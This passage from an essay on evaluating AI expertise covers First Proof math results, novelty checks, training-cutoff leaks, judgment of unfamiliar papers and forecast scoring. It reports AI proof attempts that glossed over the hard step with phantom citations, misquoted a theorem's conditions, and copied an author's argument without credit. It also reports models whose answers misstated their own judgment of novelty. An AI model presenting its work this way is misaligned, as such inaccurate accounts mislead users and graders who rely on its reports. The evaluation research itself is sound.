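For the next round the organisers ran the systems themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems with proofs of up to eight pages. Another specialist checked each human proof before the test, which guards against wrong official answers like those that got into Humanity's Last Exam. The mathematicians who wrote the proofs also stated in advance what was new in their argument and how hard it had been to find. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt, with no human help. Thirty mathematicians then graded the answers, at least two to each, without knowing which system had written them. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning repairs so easy that the referee wouldn't need to see them.

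ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, passed six problems. A harness is a program that calls existing models many times and has them check one another's work. UCLA's harness and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed five each, and Princeton's harness, which had technical trouble, passed one. ProofCouncil gave no answer to Problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors. Because some answers were close to the pass mark, Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives ProofCouncil six or seven and ChatGPT four or five.

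Abouzaid and colleagues found that when the systems failed, they tended to work out the routine steps in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest one, often with a reference to "standard arguments" or to a paper that didn't contain the result. On Problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the one it had to prove and deduced the result from it. It credited the theorem to a real paper by the problem's author, but that paper doesn't contain it. On Problem 5, it cited a real result but changed "almost everywhere" to "everywhere", which hid the whole difficulty. The report notes that a non-expert would have had trouble finding this error. In other submissions, the systems proved a weaker theorem or tried to prove something false.

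An examiner can use this pattern in any field. Before the test, the question writer identifies the difficult step, and graders read that part of the answer first. If they grade the answer as a whole, ten pages of correct routine work can keep them from noticing that the paragraph on the difficult step is missing.

The test can't support the headline of Nature's report on the results, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026). The humans got ten out of ten because the organisers only accepted problems that somebody had already solved. No mathematician had to answer ten problems from ten fields in 24 hours, and very few would pass five. The pass rate of experts is therefore unknown, and so is the likelihood ratio of a pass or a fail.

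### Newness and difficulty

The authors' statements let readers compare the systems' results with how long people had taken and what was already in print. The table covers the six problems whose authors gave a time, using the times Abouzaid and colleagues report.

| Problem | Authors' time | Nearest published work | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, computability | Several days | Recent papers with similar arguments | 3 of 4 |
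| 2, Möbius bands | About 4 years, off and on, for a related conjecture | The author's own proof of that conjecture | 3 of 4 |
| 4, maps between four-dimensional boxes | About two weeks, part-time | A known technique, in a somewhat different setting | 0 of 4 |
| 5, a random heat equation | 4–5 weeks | Work that stopped short of the result | 1 of 4 |
| 6, lattices | 4–5 months, including work on a larger conjecture | One related paper with a very different argument | 2 of 3 |
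| 7, a new geometric object | 3–4 hours | Similar definitions, but not this one | 4 of 4 |

The time people needed is a poor guide to how hard a problem is for these systems. No system came close to proving Problem 4, which took its author two weeks, while two systems wrote flawless proofs for Problem 6, which came out of months of work. A new concept wasn't much of an obstacle either, since Problem 7 rests on a definition that appears to be completely new and was the only problem that all four systems solved.

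Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the published literature, in subject or in the ideas of the proof. That fits the view that language models interpolate. But she based this on three problems, after the results were known, and the lattice problem seems to have been far from the literature too. To test the idea properly, referees would have to rate each problem's distance from published work before any system tried it.

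### October 2026

In the third round, four months later, First Proof (2026) set ten problems with proofs of up to 12 pages, and each was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil, now built mainly on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed nine, and GPT-6 Astra alone passed seven. MerLean, another academic harness, passed four, Anthropic's Siege three and the open-weight system Humanize none, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). The problems were different, so the rise from six to nine isn't an exact measure of progress. Ten problems is also a very small sample. Even if they were chosen at random, a score of seven would be compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. Still, the results show that these systems can prove some research lemmas that have no published proof.

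ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's $36. An examiner is always testing a system together with its budget, and should report both.

Referees now scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a withheld answer counted as zero. If a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, answering would raise a system's expected score only when it was more likely to be right than wrong. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege withheld five answers. Three of the five it submitted were correct. This scoring suits a test for pretenders because it rewards a candidate for knowing the limits of its competence.

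### Forgotten proofs

First Proof used problems whose setters knew a solution and believed that nobody had published it. Collections of open problems, such as Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set of September 2026, contain questions that nobody is known to have solved. For these, the examiner has no answer to compare with, and the claim that a problem is new depends on what the collection's maintainers have read.

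Experts can easily miss a published answer to a question they believe is open. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the database that listed them as open, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found solutions in papers that Bloom didn't know about (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Finding them was useful, but a system that only pretends to have expertise would also be good at it.

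People who build such collections have started to allow for this. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) lists 200 research problems, including 110 for which the compilers have located a solution and 90 that they treat as open. It gives the month of each solution and notes whether the solvers disclosed using AI. *Bolzano* (2026), a report on a system for attacking open problems, counts rediscoveries of known results and proofs of weaker versions of the question among the system's failures. It lists checking for novelty among the current obstacles to the work.

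Checking is harder when a system produces many results at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines OpenAI's October release of results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had posed to a model. OpenAI claims full solutions to about 234 problems, which is 63% of the 372 and 6% of those posed. Complete computer-checked proofs accompany 42% of the results, but at the time of writing nobody had confirmed that the checked statements matched the problems mathematicians had asked about. Computer checking also can't show whether a proof is new. Anyone who uses open problems as a test should fix the list beforehand and count the failures.

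### Checking that a question is new

The examiner starts by writing down the intended answer, the idea that is supposed to be new, and the closest published work. Several AI systems with web access should then search for the result under other names and in neighbouring fields. They will search better if they have the intended answer, because a precedent may share its method but none of its vocabulary. The examiner needs an account that stores nothing, as was used for the second batch. Two problems were dropped from that batch at this stage, one because a model's response immediately reduced it to a published result, and the other because an AI search found a reference from which the answer followed quickly.

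It also helps to show the question to someone from another field and ask where they have seen it before. An ecologist, for example, would recognise the proofreaders' problem at once. The examiner then tries the question on the pretenders described earlier and keeps it private until the test.

The literature search has to continue after the test, because a correct answer provides new search terms. The first problem of the second batch passed the preliminary search, but the referees then pointed to several papers with similar arguments, and one thought that an expert who knew this work could have solved the problem in a few hours. Referees should name the closest published argument for every answer that passes, and compare the answer with the idea the author had written down. If the system keeps logs, somebody should check which pages it opened. Outside specialists can also help. When one of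 the open problems in its tests came from one of its own authors, *ProofCouncil* (2026) had three external experts review the solution, and they judged the results new and the argument probably correct.

None of this proves that a question is new, since a precedent may be in an old thesis that nobody has scanned. The examiner can report who searched and how, and repeat the search before anyone relies on the result. If a precedent turns up, the question should move to the part of the test that measures knowledge of the literature.

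### When the problem is new and the method is not

Problem 2 of the second batch came from Richard Schwartz, who had proved a conjecture about paper Möbius bands, loops made by joining the ends of a strip after a half-twist. He restated the problem for a different class of maps so that nobody could apply his theorem directly. A system would have to find its own proof, or notice that his paper was relevant and translate the argument. He expected that a good graduate student who knew the paper could do the translation fairly quickly, and that without the paper the problem might take years. Three systems passed, all by translating his argument. Some copied his terms and labels without citing him, which Abouzaid and colleagues say would have counted as plagiarism in a human submission.

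A pass on this problem shows more than recall. The systems had to recognise the right paper and rebuild its argument where the theorem didn't apply, and Princeton's system failed because it applied the theorem anyway. A pass is evidence that a system can do what a good student could with the right paper in hand, but it doesn't show that the system could have found the central idea, which had taken Schwartz about four years.

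Whether that is enough depends on what the examiner wants to detect. Much of experts' work consists of applying a known method to a problem where nobody has tried it. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer writes that his own favourite trick, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics, appears in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that could hardly be more different. He calls the solutions deeply creative. They apply a published method to problems where no published work had used it.

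If the examiner is looking for the ability to produce new ideas, a system that only translates counts as a pretender, and Problem 2 is a poor test. Suppose 60% of experts and 50% of such pretenders could translate the proof, so that a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. On a problem with no similar published argument, the rates might be 30% and 5%, which gives a ratio of 6, although most experts would fail. The examiner should therefore report passes separately by how close the nearest published argument was, because eight passes by translation are little evidence that a system can solve a problem with no such argument to translate.

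A system that solves a problem needing a new idea has still done only part of a researcher's work. Abouzaid and colleagues point out that First Proof tests the last and most clearly defined stage of mathematical research, after somebody has chosen the question and built the framework for answering it. In a field whose researchers still disagree about which questions to ask, the earlier stage may be most of the work.

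## Using developments after the training cutoff

First Proof depended on mathematicians who had solved a problem and told nobody. An examiner who can't find such people can ask about work that appeared after the candidate's training cutoff, the date after which nothing should have entered its training data. Every active field produces new work each week. Recent work is a weaker safeguard than an unpublished proof, though. If the examiner has the date right, the candidate didn't see the paper in training, but it probably saw most of the paper's ideas, which are usually older, and it may be able to look up the rest.

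### Finding the effective cutoff

Developers announce a cutoff to warn users that later information may be unreliable, but they don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). Asking the model for its cutoff is even less reliable. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues gave models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news, such as the date of an actor's death, and looked for the event dates at which scores dropped. Grok-4's scores dropped at late 2024, in line with the cutoff that xAI had declared, but the model gave its cutoff as November 2023. GPT-OSS-120B's scores dropped at September 2023, although OpenAI had declared July 2024 and the model gave September 2021.

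Some models have several cutoffs. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 points out of 2 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that, perhaps because Anthropic trained it in stages. The cutoff can also differ between sources, such as Wikipedia and news sites. *Dated Data* (2024) traces this partly to the large amount of old text in new collections of web pages.

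A drop in scores shows when a model's knowledge becomes sparse, which helps a user decide how far to trust it. An examiner needs the date after which the model has no knowledge of events, which may be months later. Refusals can hide knowledge from the period in between. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 denied knowledge of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that this may have been a guess, since press reports in October had discussed a possible visit.

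The safest cutoff date to use is the model's release date, provided the developer doesn't change the model afterwards. The examiner can also check the date for the field being tested by describing findings from papers published after it and asking the model who reported them. If the model identifies none of 100 papers, it could still be able to identify up to about 3% of such work.

### Closing the leaks

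Search is the largest source of leaked information about later developments. Many search engines let users exclude pages published after a given date, but the dates are often wrong. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and excluded everything after September. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize. Even correctly dated pages can reveal later events, because a present-day search engine ranks them. A search for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 returned articles on American politics, although the date had little political significance until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. An examiner who wants to allow search should save a collection of papers on the chosen date and let candidates search it by keyword.

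Information from after the cutoff can also reach a model through later training and instructions. A developer may declare a cutoff for the main training text and then train the model on people's more recent ratings of its answers. The instructions that come with a chatbot may contain news. Claude's instructions reportedly included who had become president in January 2025, two months after its cutoff.

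Publication dates are misleading because researchers post preprints and give talks long before a journal prints their work. *SciTBERT* (2026), which presents a family of scientific language models with one cutoff per year, dates each text by the latest time it could have been written, which keeps texts of uncertain date out of the training data. An examiner choosing test items should instead date each result by the earliest time an outsider could have heard of it. The researchers who produced the result can say when they first presented it.

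Finally, a question can give away its answer because its writer knows how things turned out. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking a model in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If the model can assume that the examiner already has the answer, it can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. In one published set of forecasting questions, at least 10% were trivial for similar reasons. On another set, simple classifiers that looked for shortcuts in the questions got more than 80% right.

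Questions drawn from research papers have a similar weakness. Authors mostly publish methods that worked, so a candidate asked whether a new method reduced errors can score well by always saying yes. The examiner should include some methods that failed, and try the questions on people who know nothing about the field. If those people do better than chance, the wording is revealing the answers.

### Pairing later items with earlier ones

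A low score on new items may only mean that they are harder than the old ones. To control for this, the examiner pairs each new item with an equally difficult old one on a similar topic. The examiner can check that the difficulty matches by testing an older model whose cutoff comes before both items, since neither answer was in its training data.

Suppose the older model gets 42% of the earlier items right and 40% of the later ones, while the candidate gets 80% and 55%. The candidate's score drops by 25 percentage points and the older model's by 2, so about 23 points of the candidate's drop probably occur because it had read about the earlier items. With 40 items in each half, though, the 95% interval for a drop of 25 points runs from about 5 to 45.

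The score on the later items is the evidence of competence. The drop from the earlier score shows how misleading that score would have been, but it doesn't measure incompetence, because experts also know the earlier results from reading. A candidate that falls from 50% to 25% has the same drop as one that falls from 80% to 55%, but is much worse at the new items.

### Asking what happened and asking what to make of it

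Many questions about recent work only test access to news. No amount of physics tells a candidate what a laboratory announced last month, and a search engine will. Such questions are good for finding a cutoff and useless for testing judgment. (Asking for a forecast before the result is known is another matter, which the next section covers.)

An examiner who wants to test judgment can give every candidate a new paper and ask what it changes, whether to believe it and what to check next. No candidate then has an advantage from having already heard of the paper, and the paper doesn't contain the answers.

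Joe Weber's 1996 paper with B. Radak shows why this can be hard. Weber founded the search for gravitational waves with detectors on Earth, but by about 1975 most of his colleagues had stopped believing his claims to have found them. In the 1996 paper, he and Radak reported a correlation between his detector's signals and gamma-ray bursts, flashes of high-energy radiation from space. If they had been right, the work would have deserved a Nobel Prize. Harry Collins recalls in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (2017) that he asked around among the physicists and found that he was the only person who had read the paper.

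In 2015 Paul Ginsparg, the founder of the physics preprint server arXiv, ran Weber's paper through the server's automated screen, which didn't flag it. The screen checks whether a paper's technical vocabulary matches that of an existing research community, then whether its use of the most common words resembles a scientist's. Over a year it had flagged 88% of the physics submissions that human moderators rejected, excluding those it couldn't process. *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge* (Collins, Reyes-Galindo and Ginsparg, 2017) reports that the screen would have flagged another paper the physicists had dismissed, the professor's attack on the standard detector design. The screen can therefore identify, from text alone, some of the papers that experts ignore.

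Collins calls the missing skill domain-specific discrimination, which he defines as "the 'non-technical' expertise used by technical experts to judge their fellow experts". A scientist from a neighbouring specialty may lack it. When Luis Reyes-Galindo was a young physicist, he and his colleagues cited a 1978 article on the pressure of sound waves. It had appeared in a leading acoustics journal, and a senior co-author who had published in acoustics approved it. A referee objected that the article belonged to a "silly polemic" of the 1970s. Counting citations wouldn't have helped either, because by 2015 the article had 93 and Weber's paper had eight, three of them by Collins. The screen passed the 1978 article too, although the only evidence of its poor reputation is that referee's objection.

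The skill can matter outside the laboratory. In 1999 Thabo Mbeki urged South African parliamentarians to read the literature on the internet about whether the HIV drug AZT was dangerous. They could find papers by once-leading scientists saying it was. Specialists no longer took those papers seriously, but a reader had to know the specialists to learn that.

Weber's paper is no longer a good probe, because Collins has written about it and any current model can repeat his account. arXiv's 2015 screen doesn't show how a current language model would judge an unfamiliar paper like it, because the screen only compared word patterns. To find out, an examiner can collect papers that appeared after the candidate's release, ask several experts separately how seriously they take each one, and keep those on which most of them agree. The set should contain equal numbers of respected and ignored papers,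 with similar journals and styles.

It helps to give the candidate each paper with and without the authors' names. If its verdict changes without the names, it was relying on reputation, as experts often do. That may be acceptable in a referee with limited time, but it won't help with a paper by an unknown author. Experts may also be ignoring a paper that is right. Collins and colleagues stress that they measured credibility, not truth, so the examiner should return to the items when other groups have tried to replicate the results.

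The prompt must leave the candidate free to disbelieve the paper. Collins and colleagues gave versions of ChatGPT ten fringe physics papers each and told them to treat the papers as authoritative. The answers were fluent, but the physicists scored them 0 to 2 out of 10, compared with 6 to 10 for ordinary ChatGPT. As with the overweight neutron star, the instructions may have kept the models from objecting.

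Citation data can't replace the experts. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) tests judgment of research taste on 300 papers from six disciplines. Its developers chose the papers partly by using an index computed from bibliographic records. The more weight such an index gives to citations, the higher the 1978 acoustics article will score.

To find out how much a result changes the candidate's mind, the examiner can ask for a probability before and after showing it. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, did this with biological hypotheses, such as that a drug makes a gene less active in a certain type of cancer cell. They showed models up to 16 related experimental results, one at a time. A model that moves from 50% to 80% has multiplied the odds by 4, which treats the new result as having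 a likelihood ratio of 4. If such results only double the odds that the hypothesis is true, the model has overreacted. The models in the study generally overreacted, and they also gave too little weight to results from different drugs that work in the same way. The experiments came from published studies, so an examiner would need to repeat this with data that appeared after the models' release.

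A good answer about what to check next names a check that could reverse the verdict. For a claimed correlation like Weber's, that might be whether the authors chose the time window before they looked at the data. Advice to collect more data would apply to any paper, so it doesn't show expertise.

### How models place work they have not seen

In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) used a date barrier to test whether models recognise that a research question is still open. He took 40 questions from the highest-rated papers accepted at COLM 2026, a conference on language models, using only those with no public version before July 2026. He removed the names that the papers had coined, limited the models' searches to work available before the submission deadline, and excluded the paper that answered each question.

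Each of six current systems then got the question twice, in separate sessions. In the first, a researcher about to start a project asked whether anyone had studied the topic. In the second, the system had to answer yes or no, using the papers it had found in the first. Two AI models classified the answers from the first session.

| System | Chose "no, unstudied" | Said so plainly in the ordinary answer |
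|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% |

In most of the other ordinary answers, the systems called the question open but said related work had already answered most of it. They claimed that each of 43 cited papers either answered the question or differed from it in only one important part. An independent check rejected 34 of these claims, and the systems rejected 31 of those 34 when asked to check the papers separately. Across 22 models that all read the same papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had a larger gap between their judgments and their answers (the correlation between capability and gap was 0.81).

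Astra would have failed a test that used only the ordinary request and passed one that used only the forced choice. The problem seems to be mainly in how the systems report their judgments. When Zyskind built the answer from a template that stated Astra's verdict first and then used its checks of the papers, the share of plain answers rose from 8% to 95%. An examiner should therefore ask in both ways and report both results.

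The 98% score on the forced choice is weaker evidence of judgment than it looks, because all 40 questions were open and a candidate that always said no would have scored 100%. Zyskind therefore also built matched sets from questions that published papers had answered, changing one or two important parts of each, such as the method or the outcome, to make questions that nobody seemed to have studied. The six systems averaged between 89% and 99% on the studied and open questions, but that result depends partly on knowing the literature. When he withheld the papers that answered the studied questions, Astra recognised 92% of those questions as studied if it could name the paper from memory, and 21% if it couldn't.

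No human experts took the test, and an AI model did the independent check of the papers. The questions come mostly from machine learning, and a careful scholar might call some of them partly answered.

### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can also train a model only on text from before a chosen date in the past, which gives them decades of later developments to ask about. Telling a current model to forget what came later doesn't reliably work, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), especially when the later knowledge is only indirectly related to the question.

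One of the largest of these models is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English published before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a smaller model on 54 billion tokens and tested it on 2,344 events to see what it knew and whether it kept to its cutoff. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TimeCapsule*, trained a model only on texts from 1800 to 1875, and it described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung" when asked about one.

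An examiner might ask the 1913 model to derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The tasks set for talkie have been more modest. *Introducing talkie* measures how surprising short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events are to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most of all for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The Daily Pac (2026) describes another test, of whether a model with no knowledge of digital computers can learn to write Python programs from examples alone.

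A model trained on old text can still contain later knowledge. AI Beat (2026) reports that talkie contains some information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the Second World War. A library may file a reprint under its original date even though it has a modern introduction. Recent AI-based software for reading scanned pages sometimes inserts modern facts, so talkie's developers used conventional text recognition and accepted noisier text. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, they also used a language model as a judge when they trained talkie to follow instructions. If the judge rated modern-sounding answers higher, the training could have passed on some later knowledge. Luo and colleagues guarded against this by limiting the training answers to words found in the historical documents.

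Talkie's developers trained a second model with the same design and the same amount of computing, but on modern web text. An examiner can ask both models the same question about a discovery made in 1950 and compare the results, so there is no need to match an old question with a new one. However, their training data differs in quality as well as date, because scanned books are noisier than web pages.

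If talkie rediscovered something important, it would show that training on earlier text can be enough to make the discovery. A failure would be weak evidence about a current system, which is far larger and has read much more. Neither result would replace a test of the candidate itself.

### When the barrier fails

A training cutoff keeps later developments from a candidate system only until its next version. In RINoBench, models predict how novel reviewers found research ideas submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2022 and 2023. Zyskind estimates that four older models recognised 13% of the ideas and six current systems recognised 55%. The current systems seemed to recognise 72% of the ideas that reviewers had rated most novel and 33% of those rated least novel. They were also more likely to describe the most novel ideas than the least novel ones as already studied, presumably because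 they had read the resulting papers.

For a newly released system, the examiner has only a few weeks of papers to choose from, so each release needs a new set of items. To compare scores between releases, the examiner can run an older model on both sets to see whether one is harder.

New items can also be too easy. Pęzik and colleagues kept only about a fifth of the roughly 8,400 questions that an AI model had extracted from the news. They rejected, for example, a question about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. An equivalent question about research would be whether a larger version of a model beat the smaller one. Piloting the items on outsiders will expose the easy ones, provided the outsiders can use only the earlier literature.

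Experts' knowledge also goes out of date. In 2015 Collins took a new test on gravitational-wave physics after several years of reduced contact with the field. Asked why a future detector should go underground, he gave most weight to the gravitational pull of air moved by the wind. When he marked the physicists' answers to this question, he thought they were wrong. His own answer had been right ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that ripples in the ground mattered more. An examiner who relied on him for that question would have marked down a correct answer.

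Collins thought that a short conversation would have filled most of his technical gaps. The examiner can do something similar by giving experts and candidates the same recent reviews to read before the test. Knowledge of the people in the field is harder to restore. When the physicists began discussing their first detection by email in September 2015, Collins saved messages from 45 of them and roughly knew 20. He estimates that he would have known 40 a few years earlier. Without knowing the writers, he often couldn't tell how seriously to take what they wrote. For items that depend on this kind of judgment, the examiner needs experts who are still working in the field.

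## Asking for predictions and scoring them

The answer to a question about a published result already exists somewhere, which is how most leaks start. An examiner can prevent them by asking about a result that doesn't exist yet, such as the outcome of a trial that is still running. Predictions also avoid part of the difficulty that Socrates raised, since a layman can often check whether they came true.

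The examiner has to wait for the results and needs many predictions, since anyone can be lucky or unlucky with one. Using results that appeared after the candidate's training cutoff avoids the wait but brings back the risk of leaks.

### Setting the question

"Will text-message reminders improve attendance at the clinic?" is too vague to score. A better question is "In the trial starting in January, will the share of patients who keep their appointments be at least 3 percentage points higher with reminders than without, according to the clinic's records on 1 June?" The examiner should also decide beforehand who will read the records and what happens to the question if the trial stops early, because once the result is in, everyone will know which interpretation favours the candidate.

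A resolution rule can fail even when the question looks precise. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built a set of 17,429 questions called CUSP from 4,760 scientific advances. They made some questions by altering a paper's findings and marking the altered version false. One asked whether, by December 2025, a method would show a certain effect on opioid receptors without stronger or longer pain relief in mice. The official answer is no, because the paper found stronger and longer relief. But one paper can't establish that nobody else found the opposite, a problem that a question about a named study doesn't have.

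Researchers often register a plan for a trial before they collect data, which gives the examiner a public description of a study whose result is still unknown. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, used such plans to test forecasts of economic experiments. One model wrote questions from the plans without seeing the papers, so its wording couldn't give away the results, and another model checked the questions. Of 14,103 questions, only 5,307 matched a result that the researchers reported, and 1,459 were usable. An examiner should therefore write many more questions than the test needs.

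The candidate should give a probability for each outcome and its reasons, and the examiner should record both before the result is known. A bare "yes" doesn't show whether the candidate is nearly certain or guessing. The reasons are useful because a correct forecast can come from a wrong argument.

### The Brier score

Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed the usual way to score probabilities in 1950. The examiner counts an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, subtracts this from the probability the candidate gave, squares the difference, and averages over all the events:

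Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Exaggerating makes the expected score worse. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 30% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 30% (0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3²) and 0.30 by saying 0%.

Suppose 30 of 100 events happen. One forecaster says 30% every time and scores 0.21. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because events given a 30% chance happened 30% of the time. But anyone who knew the overall frequency could have done the same. A second forecaster says 80% for 30 of the events, of which 24 happen, and about 9% for the other 70, of which 6 happen. The second forecaster is just as well calibrated and scores about 0.10.

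The score splits into three parts, which show where the difference comes from:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on the events and equals the share that happened times the share that didn't, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. For the other two parts, the examiner groups the events by the probability the forecaster gave them. Calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and the share of all events that happened. Both averages weight each group by its number of events. The second forecaster's resolution is 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0.086 − 0.3)², or about 0.107.

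| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 30% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Says 80% or about 9% | 0 | 0.107 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Sorts the events the same way but says 100% or 0% | 0.017 | 0.107 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

An examiner testing for expertise should look mainly at resolution, because a forecaster can be well calibrated without being an expert. The first forecaster did so by predicting the base rate, the overall frequency of the events, and game theorists have proved that even a forecaster who knows nothing can pass many calibration tests. Poor calibration is also easier to correct than poor resolution. If the events that a candidate calls certain happen 80% of the time, the user can read its 100% as 80%.

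Scores on different sets of events aren't comparable. If only 5 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who says 5% every time scores 0.048, which looks better than the second forecaster's 0.10.

Using more events also makes the comparison more precise. The second forecaster's lead of 0.107 over the first has a 95% interval of about 0.06 to 0.16. With 20 events in the same proportions, the interval would run from just below zero to 0.22. These figures assume that the events are unrelated. Forty questions about one trial may all depend on whether the treatment worked, so they provide much less evidence than forty questions about different trials. For this reason, Vivalt gives every paper the same weight, however many questions it supplied.

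### What recent studies measured

Several teams have tested whether language models can predict research results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave a model two ideas from AI research, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety training, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Their system was GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and allowed to search older papers. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, took 405 experiments in physics, biology and chemistry from papers published after March 2025 and asked for the outcome as a multiple-choice answer, a description or a number. CUSP contains questions about whether an advance would happen, which of four approaches would achieve it, how to achieve it, and when it would appear.

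Other researchers asked for the size of an effect, as Vivalt did. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), three models proposed 288 changes to small machine-learning programs and carried them out. Five models then predicted each program's new score. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4 respond to 70 survey experiments as if it were a representative sample of Americans, and compared its responses between the experimental groups.

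The last column of the table shows what a forecaster could score with a simple rule and no insight.

| Study | What the forecaster predicted | Best system | People | No insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | The better of two ideas (45 pairs) | 64.4% | 48.9% | 50% |
| Sehwag and colleagues | The result of an experiment | 26% | About 20% | 10–13% |
| Wu and colleagues | Which of four approaches worked | 79.2% | 67.0% (100 AI advances) | 25% |
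| Wu and colleagues | Whether an advance would happen | 52.6% | 73.0% (100 AI advances) | 57.0% |
| Bansal and colleagues | The change in a program's score | R² of 0.49 | Not tested | R² of 0 |
| Vivalt | The effect of an economic treatment | Squared error of 0.021 | Not tested | Squared error of 0.035 |

The 10–13% for SciPredict is what a candidate would score by guessing on the multiple-choice questions and missing everything else. About 40% of the questions are multiple choice, with three or four options each.

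### Rules that need no insight

GPT-6 Astra's forecasts in Vivalt missed the reported effects by a median of 0.053 standard deviations (a measure of how much an outcome varies from person to person). Most of the treatments had small effects, so even simple guesses would have small errors. Guessing the average of the other papers missed by a median of 0.082. Astra's mean squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily, was 39% lower than this rule's and 47% lower than that of always predicting no effect. Its forecasts therefore reflected more than the fact that economic treatments usually have small effects.

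GPT-5.4 correctly answered 49.1% of the CUSP questions about whether an advance would happen, while answering no every time would have scored 57.0%. Wu and colleagues conclude that models can reason well about science without being able to forecast it. But GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50% on advances published before its training cutoff, which it could have read about. The altered claims may be too hard to tell from the real ones, so the low score is weak evidence about forecasting.

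All the models also predicted that advances would appear later than they did, GPT-5.4 by 9.5 months on average. Guessing the mean date of the events every time would have beaten every model, although no forecaster could have known that date. Late errors are almost unavoidable because CUSP contains only advances that had appeared by March 2026, seven months after GPT-5.4's cutoff. An advance that could have come in 2026 or in 2030 is included only if it came early, so even a well-calibrated forecaster will seem too pessimistic. The examiner can avoid this by listing possible advances before anyone knows which will happen, and keeping the ones that don't. Wu and colleagues have started a separate set of questions about the future. One asked when AI agents would score 83% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use. An agent did so in May 2026, and all the models had predicted a later date.

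Bansal and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the five models they tested, correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt 82% of the time. Half of the proposed changes came from a prompt that asked for an improvement, and half from a prompt that asked for a reasonable-looking change that would make the score worse. The changes had the requested effect about 74% of the time, so a forecaster who could tell only which prompt had produced each proposal would also be right about 74% of the time. Two of the five models did worse than that. A forecaster might recognise the prompt from how the proposal is written, without judging the idea itself. The examiner can check for this by scoring the two halves separately.

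### Recognising an answer and producing one

GPT-5.4 picked the right approach from four options 79% of the time. When it had to propose an approach itself, its answers averaged 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to the one that had worked. In SciPredict, accuracy was generally highest for multiple choice, lower for descriptions, and lowest for numbers. A list of options helps a candidate that would never have thought of the right answer. It can also contain clues, because the right option describes real work and the others are invented. To check for clues, the examiner can show a candidate the options without the question. If it picks the right one much more than 25% of the time, the options contain clues to the answer.

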